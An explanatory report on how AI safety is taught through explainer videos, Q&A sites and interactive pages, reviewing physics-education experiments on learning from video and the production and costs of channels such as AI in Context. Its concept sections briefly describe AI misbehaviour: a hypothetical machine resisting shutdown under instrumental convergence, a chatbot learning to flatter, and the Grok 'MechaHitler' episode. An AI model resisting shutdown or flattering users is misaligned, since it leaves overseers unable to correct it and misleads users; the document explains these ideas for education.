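# Explainer Videos, Question-and-Answer Sites and Interactive Web Pages for Learning AI Safety

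## What the materials are and what they try to teach

Many people first learn about AI safety outside any course, from free material on the web: explainer videos, a question-and-answer site, wikis, web pages with sliders and buttons, and charts or stories about where AI is heading. Researchers, volunteers, charities and professional film-makers produce this material. They try to explain a young technical field whose members do not always use its main terms the same way.

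### The basic terms

AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?* defines AI safety as preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm. It describes alignment as one part of this work, research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Other parts are governance, which sets up institutions that make companies and governments act safely, and strategy, which includes forecasting how AI will develop. The site's writers focus on existential risk, the danger that powerful future systems could pose to humanity as a whole, and warn in a footnote that people sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably.

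Other writers define AI safety more broadly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. This covers fraud and cyberattacks as well as systems that escape human control. A beginner who reads both sources will therefore find "AI safety" used in two senses. In the broader sense, which is more useful, AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI, and AI alignment is the part concerned with making a system pursue the goals its designers and users intend.

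Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, connected in layers and loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection, and training repeatedly adjusts them using examples, so nobody writes the resulting behaviour as rules. A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Language models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, which people cannot simply read and understand. Bengio and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it gave a particular answer. The word also refers to research that tries to improve this understanding.

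### Three ideas that keep coming up

Designers often cannot write down everything they want, so they train a system on a proxy that is easier to measure. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misspecification for cases where the proxy does not fully capture what the developer meant and the system behaves in ways nobody intended. For instance, a chatbot rewarded for human approval may learn to flatter.

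Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable systems with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any task. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to collect stamps would each have reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, even if neither was malicious.

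A system can also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained agent tended to miss it and carry on to the end of the level, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned identical rewards throughout training, so both goals belong to what *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the training-compatible goal set. The designers rewarded the right thing, so this is not misspecification, though beginners easily confuse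 the two.

### Kinds of material, and who makes them

An explainer video is a short or medium-length video that introduces a topic to people who do not know it. The best-known channel of this kind in the field belongs to Robert Miles, a British presenter with a computer science background. In an informal poll of about fifty people for *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), everyone named him first. Miles speaks mainly to viewers who are comfortable with technical subjects. Oliver Habryka explained a grant to Miles in a report by the charitable Long-Term Future Fund (2020), writing that Miles wanted to interest future researchers rather than reach the largest possible audience.

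Some video makers instead cover news and research papers as they appear. For example, the TikTok account parthknowsai posts daily videos on AI news, which sometimes cover safety papers, according to the directory of video makers in *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?* (Messinger, 2025).

Readers who prefer text can use a question-and-answer site or a wiki. On AISafety.info, which a team of specialists and volunteers runs, a newcomer picks a question and gets a short reply. Users of the discussion forum LessWrong maintain a wiki that gives each concept its own page and links the pages together. It is mostly for people who already follow the debate, but one page, *AI Safety Public Materials*, gathers posts meant for machine-learning specialists, policymakers and the general public. The page's short introduction dates from August 2022, while the posts listed under it date from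 2014 to 2025. They include a two-minute "elevator pitch" for AI doom and an introduction to AI risk that takes more than an hour to read.

An interactive explainer is a web page that teaches by letting the reader change something and see the result. The page might hold a small neural network whose settings the reader can alter, or a debate, as in Lukas Trötzmüller's *AI Safety Arguments: An Interactive Guide* (2023). Similar browser tools, such as Neuronpedia, let researchers and students of interpretability look inside real models. Data charts and scenario websites are made for readers who want to know how fast AI is progressing. The most famous scenario is AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Messinger and Floyd, in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, describe it as combining quantitative forecasting and storytelling, with human extinction as one possible ending.

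The kinds overlap, and one can lead to another. AI 2027 was a website first and later became the subject of several popular videos. AISafety.info grew out of questions viewers left under Miles's videos.

### From Computerphile to documentary film

Miles began on Computerphile, a YouTube channel on which academics and other specialists explain computing. The episode guide TheTVDB lists him there by July 2014, explaining public-key cryptography. In September he explained artificial intelligence as a kind of optimisation, and in May 2015 he asked why machines lacked the generality of human intelligence. In June 2015, in Computerphile's eight-minute *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015), he used an imaginary stamp-collecting machine to show the danger of assuming that a general AI would think like a person.

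Miles returned to the theme with a series on safety research. In the first video, Computerphile's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2017), he looked for a more concrete example than the stamp collector. Days later, in *AI "stop button" problem*, Miles (2017) discussed how to fit a general AI with an off switch. Both videos teach instrumental convergence, since a machine that someone has switched off or reprogrammed will not achieve its present goal.

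On his own channel Miles went further into the theory, covering topics including instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The audience grew slowly. Habryka said the videos averaged about 20,000 views when the Long-Term Future Fund made an earlier grant, and usually more than 100,000 by September 2020. He also called Miles the first skilled person in the community concerned with existential risk to work on video full-time. By November 2023 the channel had 145,000 subscribers, according to *Education & advocacy for AI safety*, an AGI Show interview with Miles.

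The question-and-answer site AISafety.info had its soft launch in October 2023. In May 2024, Nicky Case, who makes illustrated and interactive web pages, released an explainer called *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*.

Explainer videos reached a larger scale in 2025, when 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context with a paid staff and an outside crew for cameras, lights and sound. Its first long film retold the AI 2027 scenario. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the film had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes) of watching by that December. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* estimates 31.6 million minutes of watching for all the videos on Miles's channel. That estimate is rough because it assumes that people watch a third of each video,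 but it could be well off and still be lower than the film's total.

General educational producers also took up the subject. Crash Course, which already made lessons on many other subjects, opened a series on the future of AI with *The History of AI Explained* (2025). In France, a video on which the AI safety centre CeSIA advised drew nearly five million views, according to Messinger, who got the figure from a reader of the directory.

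The change affected both what viewers are taught and how many viewers there are. Messinger and Floyd chose a scenario for their first film because they thought a video arguing directly for existential risk would need viewers who already trusted them. They wanted to reach people who had been following AI "lightly" and had not made up their minds. Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that the film had passed 10 million views and that their second, about an episode known as MechaHitler, had passed 3 million. They also wrote that they had been approaching their central message indirectly. Their third film, in March 2026, was the first to go through a whole argument for why people might lose control of AI. They based it on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and interviewed Soares for five hours.

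The most popular of the three films gives a vivid account of one possible future, but less of the reasoning for expecting it. It is unclear whether the wider public wants that reasoning. Jacob Peacock, commenting on the third film, praised its story and production but suspected it was too technical for a general audience, and asked whether anyone had tested it with one.

### Learning without a course

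Unlike a university course, YouTube has no enrolment, set order of topics, examinations or teacher to notice when someone has misunderstood. Search results and recommendations determine what comes next, so a person may well see the stop-button problem before learning what a neural network is. The makers can count views but, without enrolment, cannot go back to the same people a month later. Because there is no assessment, neither the makers nor the viewer find out whether the viewer could tell a misspecified goal from a misgeneralised one.

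The lack of a teacher matters most when an explanation fails. Simon Newstead, another commenter on the March 2026 film, could not see how the AI in the story had stopped its competitors, or why the virus it released stopped at 10%. A student in a classroom could ask and get an answer in two minutes. Newstead posted the question on a forum where the film's makers might read it, but a viewer who does not write in has to guess or stay confused.

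Miles saw a related problem early. In a 2021 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions*, he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that people enjoyed his videos and then went on with their lives because they had no clear next step. He had just opened a chat server, at first for about a hundred paying supporters, where a bot posted viewers' questions for the group to answer. Messinger and Floyd later built a web page to direct their viewers to more background, skills or opportunities. The server and the web page partly substitute for a teacher, but they reach only people who look for them.

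The material still matters. Miles argued in the same interview that people tend to credit an idea to the most respectable source they plausibly can, and will cite a book when they have only seen a video about it. If so, surveys that ask people where their ideas came from will understate the influence of video. He had no measurements to support this, but it is plausible, and it is a reason to examine this material as closely as a textbook.

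### Accuracy, currency and effect

Accuracy is the match between what the material conveys and what the research supports, and a piece can fail on it by omission. Take CoinRun again. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and then varied the training. An agent that had trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere in it. An explainer that ended with the agent running past the coin would contain no false sentence, yet it could leave a learner thinking that nothing can be done. (The opposite mistake is to assume that a remedy for a toy game will work wherever designers cannot foresee what needs varying.)

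Currency is how well material matches the present state of the field. Statements about what AI can do go out of date much faster than explanations of instrumental convergence. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A script that used the older figure was wrong by a factor of three within a year, and the newer figure is now out of date too. A wiki editor can change a number in a minute, but a film-maker has to re-edit the film or leave the error in.

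The effect on the learner is the hardest of the three to observe. Messinger's figures for the first AI in Context film work out to a little over nine minutes of watching per view. That measures attention, but it does not show whether viewers could afterwards explain the argument to a friend or recognise a misspecified goal in an example that was not in the film.

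## What experiments show about learning from explainer videos

Finding out what viewers learned from a video requires testing them, and preferably also a second group who saw something else. Education researchers have done this for years, mostly in physics, where standard tests exist and teachers know the usual mistakes. The experiments most useful to a maker of AI videos used films about force, energy and exam nerves. They deal with two problems for any explainer: viewers arrive with their own ideas about the subject, and they are poor judges of whether they have understood it.

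Most of these studies report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If *d* is 0.5, the average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. If *d* is 0.8, that share is about 79%.

### Why words and pictures together can teach

Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for only a few new items. A viewer who meets "reward", "agent" and "policy" within ten seconds has probably filled it. *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2023) divides the mental work of learning into three kinds. Extraneous processing is effort caused by poor design, such as hunting for the part of a diagram the narrator is describing. Essential processing is the effort of taking in the material itself,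 which grows with the material's complexity. Generative processing is the effort of making sense of the material, which depends on how hard the learner tries. A designer should cut extraneous processing, keep essential processing manageable and encourage generative processing.

On Mayer's theory, video has an advantage because people process words and pictures in two separate channels, each with its own limit, and a narrated animation uses both. His basic finding, the multimedia principle, is that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. *How multimedia can improve learning and instruction* defines understanding as transfer, the ability to use what one has learned on a new problem, and this is what Mayer tests for.

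Mayer lists 13 design principles, five of them for reducing extraneous processing and three for managing essential processing. Several apply easily to a video about CoinRun, the game in which a trained agent runs past the coin. The narrator should speak the explanation instead of showing it as on-screen text, and should mention that the agent misses the coin just as it happens. Labels should appear next to the things they name. The coherence principle is the hardest for film-makers to follow, because it means removing everything the explanation does not need, including jokes and music.

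Noetel, Griffith and colleagues gathered 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies and 78,177 participants, and found significant effects for 11 design principles. Simply adding video to a course seems to help less. Krebs, Braschoß and Eitel report in *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?* that an earlier meta-analysis found a benefit of a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but they point out that it pooled explainers with lecture recordings and software tutorials.

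Muller, Lee and Sharma (2008), in *Coherence or interest*, noted that researchers had confirmed the coherence principle in laboratories, with learners who knew little about the subject and had little interest in it. But someone watching YouTube at home can leave at any moment, so an entertaining digression that distracts a laboratory participant might keep this viewer watching.

### Clear videos that taught very little

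Derek Muller, later known for the YouTube science channel Veritasium, studied this problem in his doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, *Designing Effective Multimedia for Physics Education* (2008). He focused on Newton's first and second laws, under which an object needs a force to change its motion but not to keep moving at a steady speed. Everyday experience suggests otherwise, and many students think that when a juggler throws a ball, some of the hand's force stays in the ball, carries it upwards and gradually runs out.

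In an experiment reported in *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues had first-year physics students answer 26 multiple-choice questions online, watch one of four videos chosen at random, and answer the same questions again. All four videos presented the same correct physics. Of the 678 students who took part, the researchers analysed 364, excluding, among others, those who had not finished, had rushed the test or had watched more than one video.

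| Video | Length (min:s) | What it contained | Average gain, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition | 7:02 | A concise lecture | 1.77 |
| Extended Exposition | 11:22 | The lecture plus interesting facts that were not on the test | 2.41 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | The lecture plus common mistakes, which the speaker stated and refuted | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | A student who held the same mistakes and talked them through with a tutor | 4.77 |

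Compared with the Exposition, the effect sizes were 0.79 for the Refutation and 0.83 for the Dialogue, which are large for such a small change to a script. Extra time does not explain them, because the Extended Exposition was the same length as the Dialogue. The interesting facts did not measurably reduce learning, although the coherence principle predicts that they would. Students with the weakest background gained most from hearing the mistakes. Advanced students did not gain significantly more from those versions, but they did not learn less either.

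Even after watching the Dialogue, the median student got ten of the 26 questions wrong. Among students with little earlier physics teaching, the median score afterwards, across all four videos, was only 23%. Students took the second test straight after the video, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain would have lasted a week.

Muller and Sharma, in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, give two reasons why a correct and clear explanation does so little. First, the words and situations are familiar, so a viewer with the wrong idea thinks she already knows the material and does not pay attention to the details. Second, even if she notices the new idea, she tends to recall her older, better-practised one later. Some students reported after watching that the video had presented their own misconception. They had heard that the hand must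 push harder than friction to get a book moving, which is true, and had wrongly applied this to a book already sliding at constant speed.

Hearing the mistake aloud seems to interrupt this. *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change* (Muller, Sharma and Reimann, 2008) reports experiments with 272 students, in which those who watched a dialogue reported more mental effort than those who watched a lecture, and scored higher. The dialogue viewers also tended to see themselves as similar to the student on screen. The added effort was useful, which is a reason to doubt any rule that a good explainer should feel effortless.

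Muller and Sharma report that in the 2006 study, viewers' average confidence rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale after every video, with no significant difference between videos, although the dialogue and refutation groups learned about twice as much. You therefore can tell almost nothing from a viewer's rise in confidence about which kind of video she watched or how much she learned. People often describe Muller's work differently, saying that the plain video makes viewers more confident in their errors and the dialogue unsettles them. THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* comes close to this account. It says that students called the lecture "clear" and the dialogue "confusing", and that the lecture bolstered their confidence in false theories. Those adjectives may well be right, but the measurements don't show the contrast in confidence.

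### The illusion of understanding

Christoph Kulgemeyer, a physics education researcher in Germany, and his colleagues have studied this gap under the name illusion of understanding. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, define it by four mistaken beliefs, two about the explanation and two about oneself:

- the explanation was scientifically correct;
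- it was a good, comprehensible explanation;
- I have understood the concept;
- I need no further teaching on it.

The last belief does the most harm in practice, because students who hold it may tune out in the next lesson, or stop studying if they are learning alone.

In this version all four beliefs have to be false. That is too strict for an accurate video, where the first belief is true but the viewer can still be badly wrong about the other two. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, a later publication from the same line of work, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) require only that the learner believes the explanation was correct and that she has understood the topic, and that at least one of those beliefs is wrong. This definition is more useful because many explainers contain no false sentences.

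Researchers have proposed several causes, but nobody has yet worked out how they combine. People who understand something at one level, such as what a bicycle does when the rider stops pedalling, tend to assume that they also understand the mechanism. Moving pictures can draw attention to lively details instead of relevant ones. Viewers usually only watch, so nothing exposes the gaps in their understanding. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer add the shallowing hypothesis, that people watch educational videos with the quick, superficial habits they formed on social media. They also add the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least about something to overrate themselves most.

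Kulgemeyer and Wittwer tested whether a false explanation could be as convincing as a true one. They made two videos of a little over two minutes each, with the same narrator, stick figures and golf ball. One explained correctly that a force changes an object's motion, so the ball slows down because of friction. The other taught that a moving object has force stored inside it and stops when that force runs out. The researchers randomly assigned 149 first-semester students training as primary school teachers to watch one of the videos.

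Each group learned what its video taught. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the stored-force idea rose from 0.34 to 0.65 in the misled group and barely changed in the correctly taught group. Correct knowledge rose from 0.45 to 0.63 after the correct video and stayed at about 0.5 after the false one. Both groups were equally sure that they had understood, averaging 1.66 in the misled group and 1.71 in the correctly taught group on a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to 5 (no agreement), a difference easily explained by chance. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to be more convincing because it fits everyday experience, but the data did not support that prediction.

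The students may have trusted the false video partly because a university had shown it to them. But viewers on YouTube also have little protection from misleading videos. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer cite a video from the German channel simpleclub that teaches force with the example of a powerful person who has "a lot of force". By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views and 7,441 likes against 153 dislikes. Viewers could not have seen the problem from the video's popularity or its grateful comments. The experiment suggests this is because people who have just learned the wrong thing see no reason to complain.

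### Is video worse than text?

The evidence does not show that readers judge their own understanding better than viewers do, even though several of the proposed causes point to video itself. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer cite a 2022 comparison in which 150 students received the correct force explanation either as a video or as a written page with the same words. The two groups learned about equally. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer say that belief in one's own understanding did not differ either, but the experiment found that readers were slightly surer of themselves than viewers. Perhaps people put more trust in a page that looks like a textbook. Written answers and wiki articles therefore can't be assumed to avoid the problem.

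Krebs and colleagues studied learners who watch a short video before turning to something harder, as many do. They gave 133 German students either a five-and-a-half-minute video on test anxiety or its script, followed by a ten-page textbook chapter. Before starting the chapter, some of the students also had to answer six questions, which required them to define test anxiety, give causes and remedies, invent an example and say what they had found difficult.

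Viewers of the video reported more interest (*d* = 0.82), less effort and less difficulty than readers of the script, but they did not become overconfident. When asked to predict their final test scores, all the groups guessed too low, and the video groups underestimated themselves the most. They made these guesses before reading the chapter, but underestimated themselves even more after reading it, so not having read it probably does not explain the low guesses. Low guesses may reflect the difficulty of a test as much as self-knowledge. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that video reliably produces an illusion of understanding.

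Answering questions raised average recall after the video from 14.5 to 17.6 points out of 32, but lowered it after the script from 16.4 to 13.1. Neither the medium nor the questions made a significant difference to transfer, the use of knowledge in new situations. Nobody has a good explanation for the drop in recall, and only 22 people read the script and answered questions, so it would be rash to conclude that questions after a text do harm. The best video condition beat the best text condition by only 1.2 points on recall, which gives someone choosing what to make little reason to prefer either medium.

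### Setting a task after the video

If passive watching hides gaps in understanding, having people use what they have just watched should reveal them. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer tested this twice, again with future primary school teachers, using a seven-and-a-half-minute video about four properties of energy. Energy changes form, moves from place to place, becomes less useful along the way and never changes in total amount. The low-level task was to name these properties and retell the video's own examples, a bicycle lamp and a diver. The high-level task was to apply the properties to new cases, a car driving uphill with friction and a wind turbine lighting a household lamp. Students had half an hour and could watch the video again.

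In the first study, 244 students took part in at least one session, and 184 attended the main one. About half watched the video and did the high-level task, and the rest only watched. The comparison between these two groups gave *t*(182) = 4.39 and *d* = 0.65. The abstract instead gives *t*(88) = 6.50 and *d* = 0.69 for the task's reduction of the illusion "compared to watching the video alone". Those figures actually compare the task group's belief in its own understanding before and after the task, which fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale where 5 is most sure. The arithmetic confirms this, because a paired test with 88 degrees of freedom has 89 people, and 6.50 divided by the square root of 89 is 0.69. The error hardly changes the size of the effect, but only the comparison between the two groups has a control group.

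The comparison with that control group is also imperfect, because its members rated themselves immediately after the video, while the task group did so half an hour later, on a questionnaire that had dropped or reworded some of the statements. A student who agrees that a video was easy may not agree that the task was, and this could account for part of the fall.

The bigger reservation is that spending half an hour applying the ideas made students less confident in their knowledge without increasing it. Both groups scored about the same on a separate test of energy concepts, 0.49 with the task and 0.50 without. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer argue that the task group's self-assessments were also more accurate, because they correlated more strongly with knowledge (0.36, against 0.21). With groups of this size, that difference could easily be chance. They also found that students in the bottom half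 of the knowledge test overrated themselves most. Some of that pattern appears whenever a test is noisy, because students who guess unluckily score low regardless of how they rate themselves.

The second study, with 175 students, compared the two tasks. Immediately afterwards, the high-level group was clearly less confident than students who had only watched the video (*d* = 0.81). The low-level group, which retold the video, was not. A month later, the difference between the tasks had disappeared. Across both task groups, how much students believed they knew now matched their actual knowledge fairly well, with a correlation of 0.50, but the two were unrelated among students who had only watched.

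Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer read this as a lasting benefit of tasks, but the evidence is weak because only 48 students from the three groups came back and the groups had been unequal from the start. According to the discussion section, the students who only watched had begun with more knowledge, but their reported starting score was lower than those of the other groups, 0.29 against 0.41 and 0.44. A month later they were also the least confident group, well below the middle of the scale, which makes it hard to argue that the illusion had lasted.

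There is still a modest case for giving viewers tasks, especially ones that use a new example. These lower people's confidence, at least for a while. Evidence from Krebs and colleagues suggests that questions after a video may help people remember it. We don't yet know whether either improves understanding of the topic. However, a task takes a film-maker very little effort to add, and even viewers who fail it learn something useful.

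### From physics to alignment

Some of what an alignment video teaches has a right answer. A viewer either can or cannot tell goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation, for instance. Here the physics results should carry over fairly well, and so should the method. A high-level task might describe a robot that earned its reward for emptying bins, in offices where the bins always stood by the door, and that now goes to the door in a building where they stand elsewhere. Which kind of failure is this? Someone who remembers only that "the AI wanted the wrong thing" will not know. (It is misgeneralisation, because the reward was for the right thing.)

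Videos about AI could also follow Muller's advice to voice the mistake. A character could say, as many people suppose, that a machine would have to hate humans or be conscious before it resisted being switched off, and the video could then show why a machine with a harmless goal might still have a reason to resist. When Muller wrote his scripts, physics teachers had some thirty years of research on student errors to draw on. Makers of AI videos who want to do the same should ask viewers what they think before they watch, because the mistakes experts imagine may not be the ones people make.

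In Muller's dialogue, a tutor corrects a student, and everyone who teaches physics agrees that the tutor is right. This format is harder to use for claims that experts dispute, such as how likely it is that future systems will seek power or that developers will lose control of them. If the student is a sceptic about AI risk, the dialogue presents an open objection as a beginner's error. Viewers, who tend to identify with the student, then feel corrected on a point that competent researchers have not settled. The same problem can arise when a calm engineer corrects a worried character. A video-maker can avoid it by using the format only for errors of reasoning ("only an evil machine would resist") and presenting forecasts ("such machines will resist") as disagreements between people who both know the subject.

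The illusion of understanding also takes a different form here. If experts disagree about AI risk, nobody can mark a viewer wrong for believing an explanation of it, but she can be wrong in thinking that the matter is closed or that she has heard the best reply. A researcher could test those beliefs by asking her to set out the steps of the argument and say which step critics attack and why, then having people from both sides mark the answers. If Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's result holds outside physics, viewers of a one-sided film will be about equally confident whichever side it takes, and asking them whether it was convincing won't show whether it was fair.

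It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other videos and viewers. The videos in these experiments ran from two to eleven and a half minutes and explained one idea each, and most of the viewers were first-year students who watched as part of a course. Someone who chooses to watch a long film about AI 2027 is probably more interested than those students, and is following a story as well as an explanation. That interest might make them think harder, but it might also make them more confident, which is a reason to test such films on the people who watch them. A simple test would randomly assign a few hundred viewers to one of two versions of a video, then give them a new example to work through a month later.

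## How alignment explainer videos are made and corrected

The staff of AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel, have written about their work in unusual detail. On 24 December 2025, Messinger, who heads the charity's video work, published timings, costs and viewing figures for the channel's first two films. The first, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), is the AI 2027 film. It came out on 9 July 2025 and is presented by Aric Floyd, a former actor. The second followed about three months later and is about a sudden change in the behaviour of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company that can post directly to Twitter. 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* describes Grok as turning into a Nazi-minded troll that called itself MechaHitler.

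### From idea to finished film

The team keeps a document of dozens of possible topics, along with papers and odd facts it hopes to use. It looks for stories that can convey a technical point and avoids pure explainers. For the best ideas, it sketches a title, an opening, the main events and the arguments for and against making the film. This took one to three weeks for the MechaHitler film and almost no time for the team's first film, because the AI Futures Project had already written the story and done much of the research. That must have helped the new team finish in nine weeks.

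Writing takes three or four weeks and is the main reason the channel doesn't make more films. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on the drafts. On both films the writers changed the script at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voice-over. Late changes also make expert review harder, because an adviser's approval of a draft doesn't cover a sentence added a month later. The team therefore gets the advisers' final sign-off just before release.

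An adviser who shares a film's outlook will probably notice a wrong date more easily than a missing objection. For its third film, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 80,000 Hours named two technical advisers, Steven Adler and Alex Lawsen, and interviewed people with a range of views on the book, including Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The film also covers where its makers disagree with the book, which lets viewers judge those disagreements in a way they can't judge a reviewer's comments on a script, which they never see.

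Filming takes two or three days in a rented studio, with a director of photography, a lighting chief, a sound operator and assistants. The team records interviews separately, often by video call. Editing then takes about four and a half weeks. One round of revision can bring more than 200 comments, from remarks such as "this cut feels fast" to questions about whether to refilm a scene. The editors maintain several versions at once for colleagues, graphics artists and outside reviewers.

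### Titles and thumbnails

A thumbnail is the still picture that represents a video in search results and recommendations. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the channel makes dozens for each film, most of them after release. It starts with a few, and YouTube shows different ones to different viewers and reports how each performs. A test runs for about six hours, because results at three hours are often misleading. Someone checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. The team usually changes titles and thumbnails at different times so it can tell which change affected the results.

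Even experienced staff are bad at guessing which thumbnail will perform best. The most successful thumbnail was probably made after release for two of the three films, and perhaps for all three. The team once tested thumbnails as paid adverts before release, but the results did not match how the thumbnails performed later.

When a thumbnail is clearly failing, the team drops it without waiting for statistical significance. This is a sensible way to choose a picture, since a wrong choice does little harm, but it produces weak evidence about what works in general. The team's lessons, which are based largely on three films, are that big text works, graphs do surprisingly well, and the presenter's face helps, though not always.

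### What the first two films cost, and who watched

| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Production time | about 9 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |

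Messinger labels the view counts "Dec 2024", but this should be December 2025, since neither film existed a year earlier. By spring 2026 the films had passed 10 million and 3 million views. The second film cost more mainly because crews and studios in the San Francisco Bay Area are expensive and the team spent more on travel and props.

The totals depend heavily on how staff time is valued. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* puts the first film at $126,000, using figures from Floyd. That estimate and Messinger's have almost the same direct costs, but it counts $75,200 for staff time, while Messinger's total implies about $110,000, or about $240 an hour. Someone planning a similar film would do better to plan for $50,000 in bills and about eleven weeks of one person's full-time work. Even that leaves out a lot of help, including from the charity, which told 500,000 people about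 the film in its newsletter.

The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. A comment under Messinger and Floyd's launch post gives 178,000 on the third day.

Both films averaged a little over nine minutes per view, so if the figures are consistent, the second had a higher percentage because it was shorter. An average of 29% is not especially low. Messinger's table includes a note from the chatbot Claude that 40–50% is solid for a long video, but she thought that was far too high. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, found that viewers watched about 30–35% of his. Still, an average of 29% means that at most 29% of viewings covered the whole film. If its makers save an important qualification for the last few minutes, most viewers will miss it.

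### A single presenter, an animation studio and a channel with adverts

Robert Miles works on a much smaller scale, as a single presenter who stays close to research papers. One of his series explains *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical research problems, to people with little technical knowledge. The paper supplies the topic and much of the structure, so he does not need to find a story first. A doubtful viewer can also check the videos against the paper, which is harder with a film that draws on interviews, a scenario and several months of news.

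Rational Animations turns existing writing into cartoons, often narrated by Miles. Its early subjects included the economist Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations and a series of essays called *The Most Important Century*. The services it sells to outside clients include writing, storyboarding (sketching the planned shots), visual development, animation, editing and compositing (combining the finished layers into one picture). Fixing a mistake in the script takes a few minutes of typing, but if the mistake is found after animation, the artists may have to redraw a scene.

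In the channel's early years, its head writer, who posts on forums as Writer, said that it spent far less on scripts than on animation, and expected this to continue as the team grew. Writer also hoped to hire at least one fact-checker later. The channel has spent $4.4 million in total, according to the cost-effectiveness estimate. Animation is slow even with that money, and Writer (2025), in *Our new video about goal misgeneralization, plus an apology*, apologised for finishing only four AI safety videos in 2024, fewer than planned.

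Species is far cheaper to make. When *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* collected its data, Spartz had spent about $100,000 on all his videos, and he valued his own year of work at another $100,000. The channel had cost little more than one AI in Context film. It also earns money from its videos, which the same estimate treats as a sign that people want to watch them. But demand is a poor guide to accuracy, and a maker who relies partly on advertising loses income whenever a careful title draws fewer clicks.

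### How clicks and watch time shape a film

YouTube recommends videos that people click on and keep watching, and makers think about this long before they design a thumbnail. Messinger credits the first film's success to its story, strong opening, cinematic look and emotional ending, among other things. These qualities are easier to achieve with some subjects than others. It is easier to make a film about a chatbot that starts praising Hitler than about a method for measuring what a model knows, which usually has no characters or plot even if it is important to the field.

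On 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* page, the blurb for the third film describes its core argument as "simpler than you'd expect" and adds, "That's why it's scary." Viewers learn how to feel about the argument before they hear it. The film's title, "If anyone builds it, does everyone die?", is more cautious because it turns the book's flat prediction into a question.

Rational Animations' *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* has a lurid but accurate title. The video is about a real programming error that gave a language model the goal of producing the sexual text its trainers wanted it to avoid. One viewer praised it as "good clickbait" because it linked the theory of misalignment to something that had happened.

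When Rational Animations was new, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that its titles looked like clickbait, and one said it was hard to tell whether the content was sound science. The channel changed its titles and thumbnails and hid one of its weaker videos. Its head writer still thought that YouTube creators should be as interesting as possible while staying correct, and saw some conflict between being safe and being engaging. Muller's studies of physics videos suggest the conflict is milder than film-makers fear, since adding interesting facts did not measurably reduce learning.

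Clicks and watch time don't fully determine how many views a video gets. The MechaHitler film had a higher click-through rate than the AI 2027 film but drew less than a third as many views. Messinger suspects that people shared it less and that its ending had less emotional force. Links from outside YouTube brought 4% of the AI 2027 film's views and 1.1% of the MechaHitler film's, but that 4% was only about 360,000 views, so sharing cannot directly explain a gap of six million. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice, but Messinger saw no clear jump in views afterwards.

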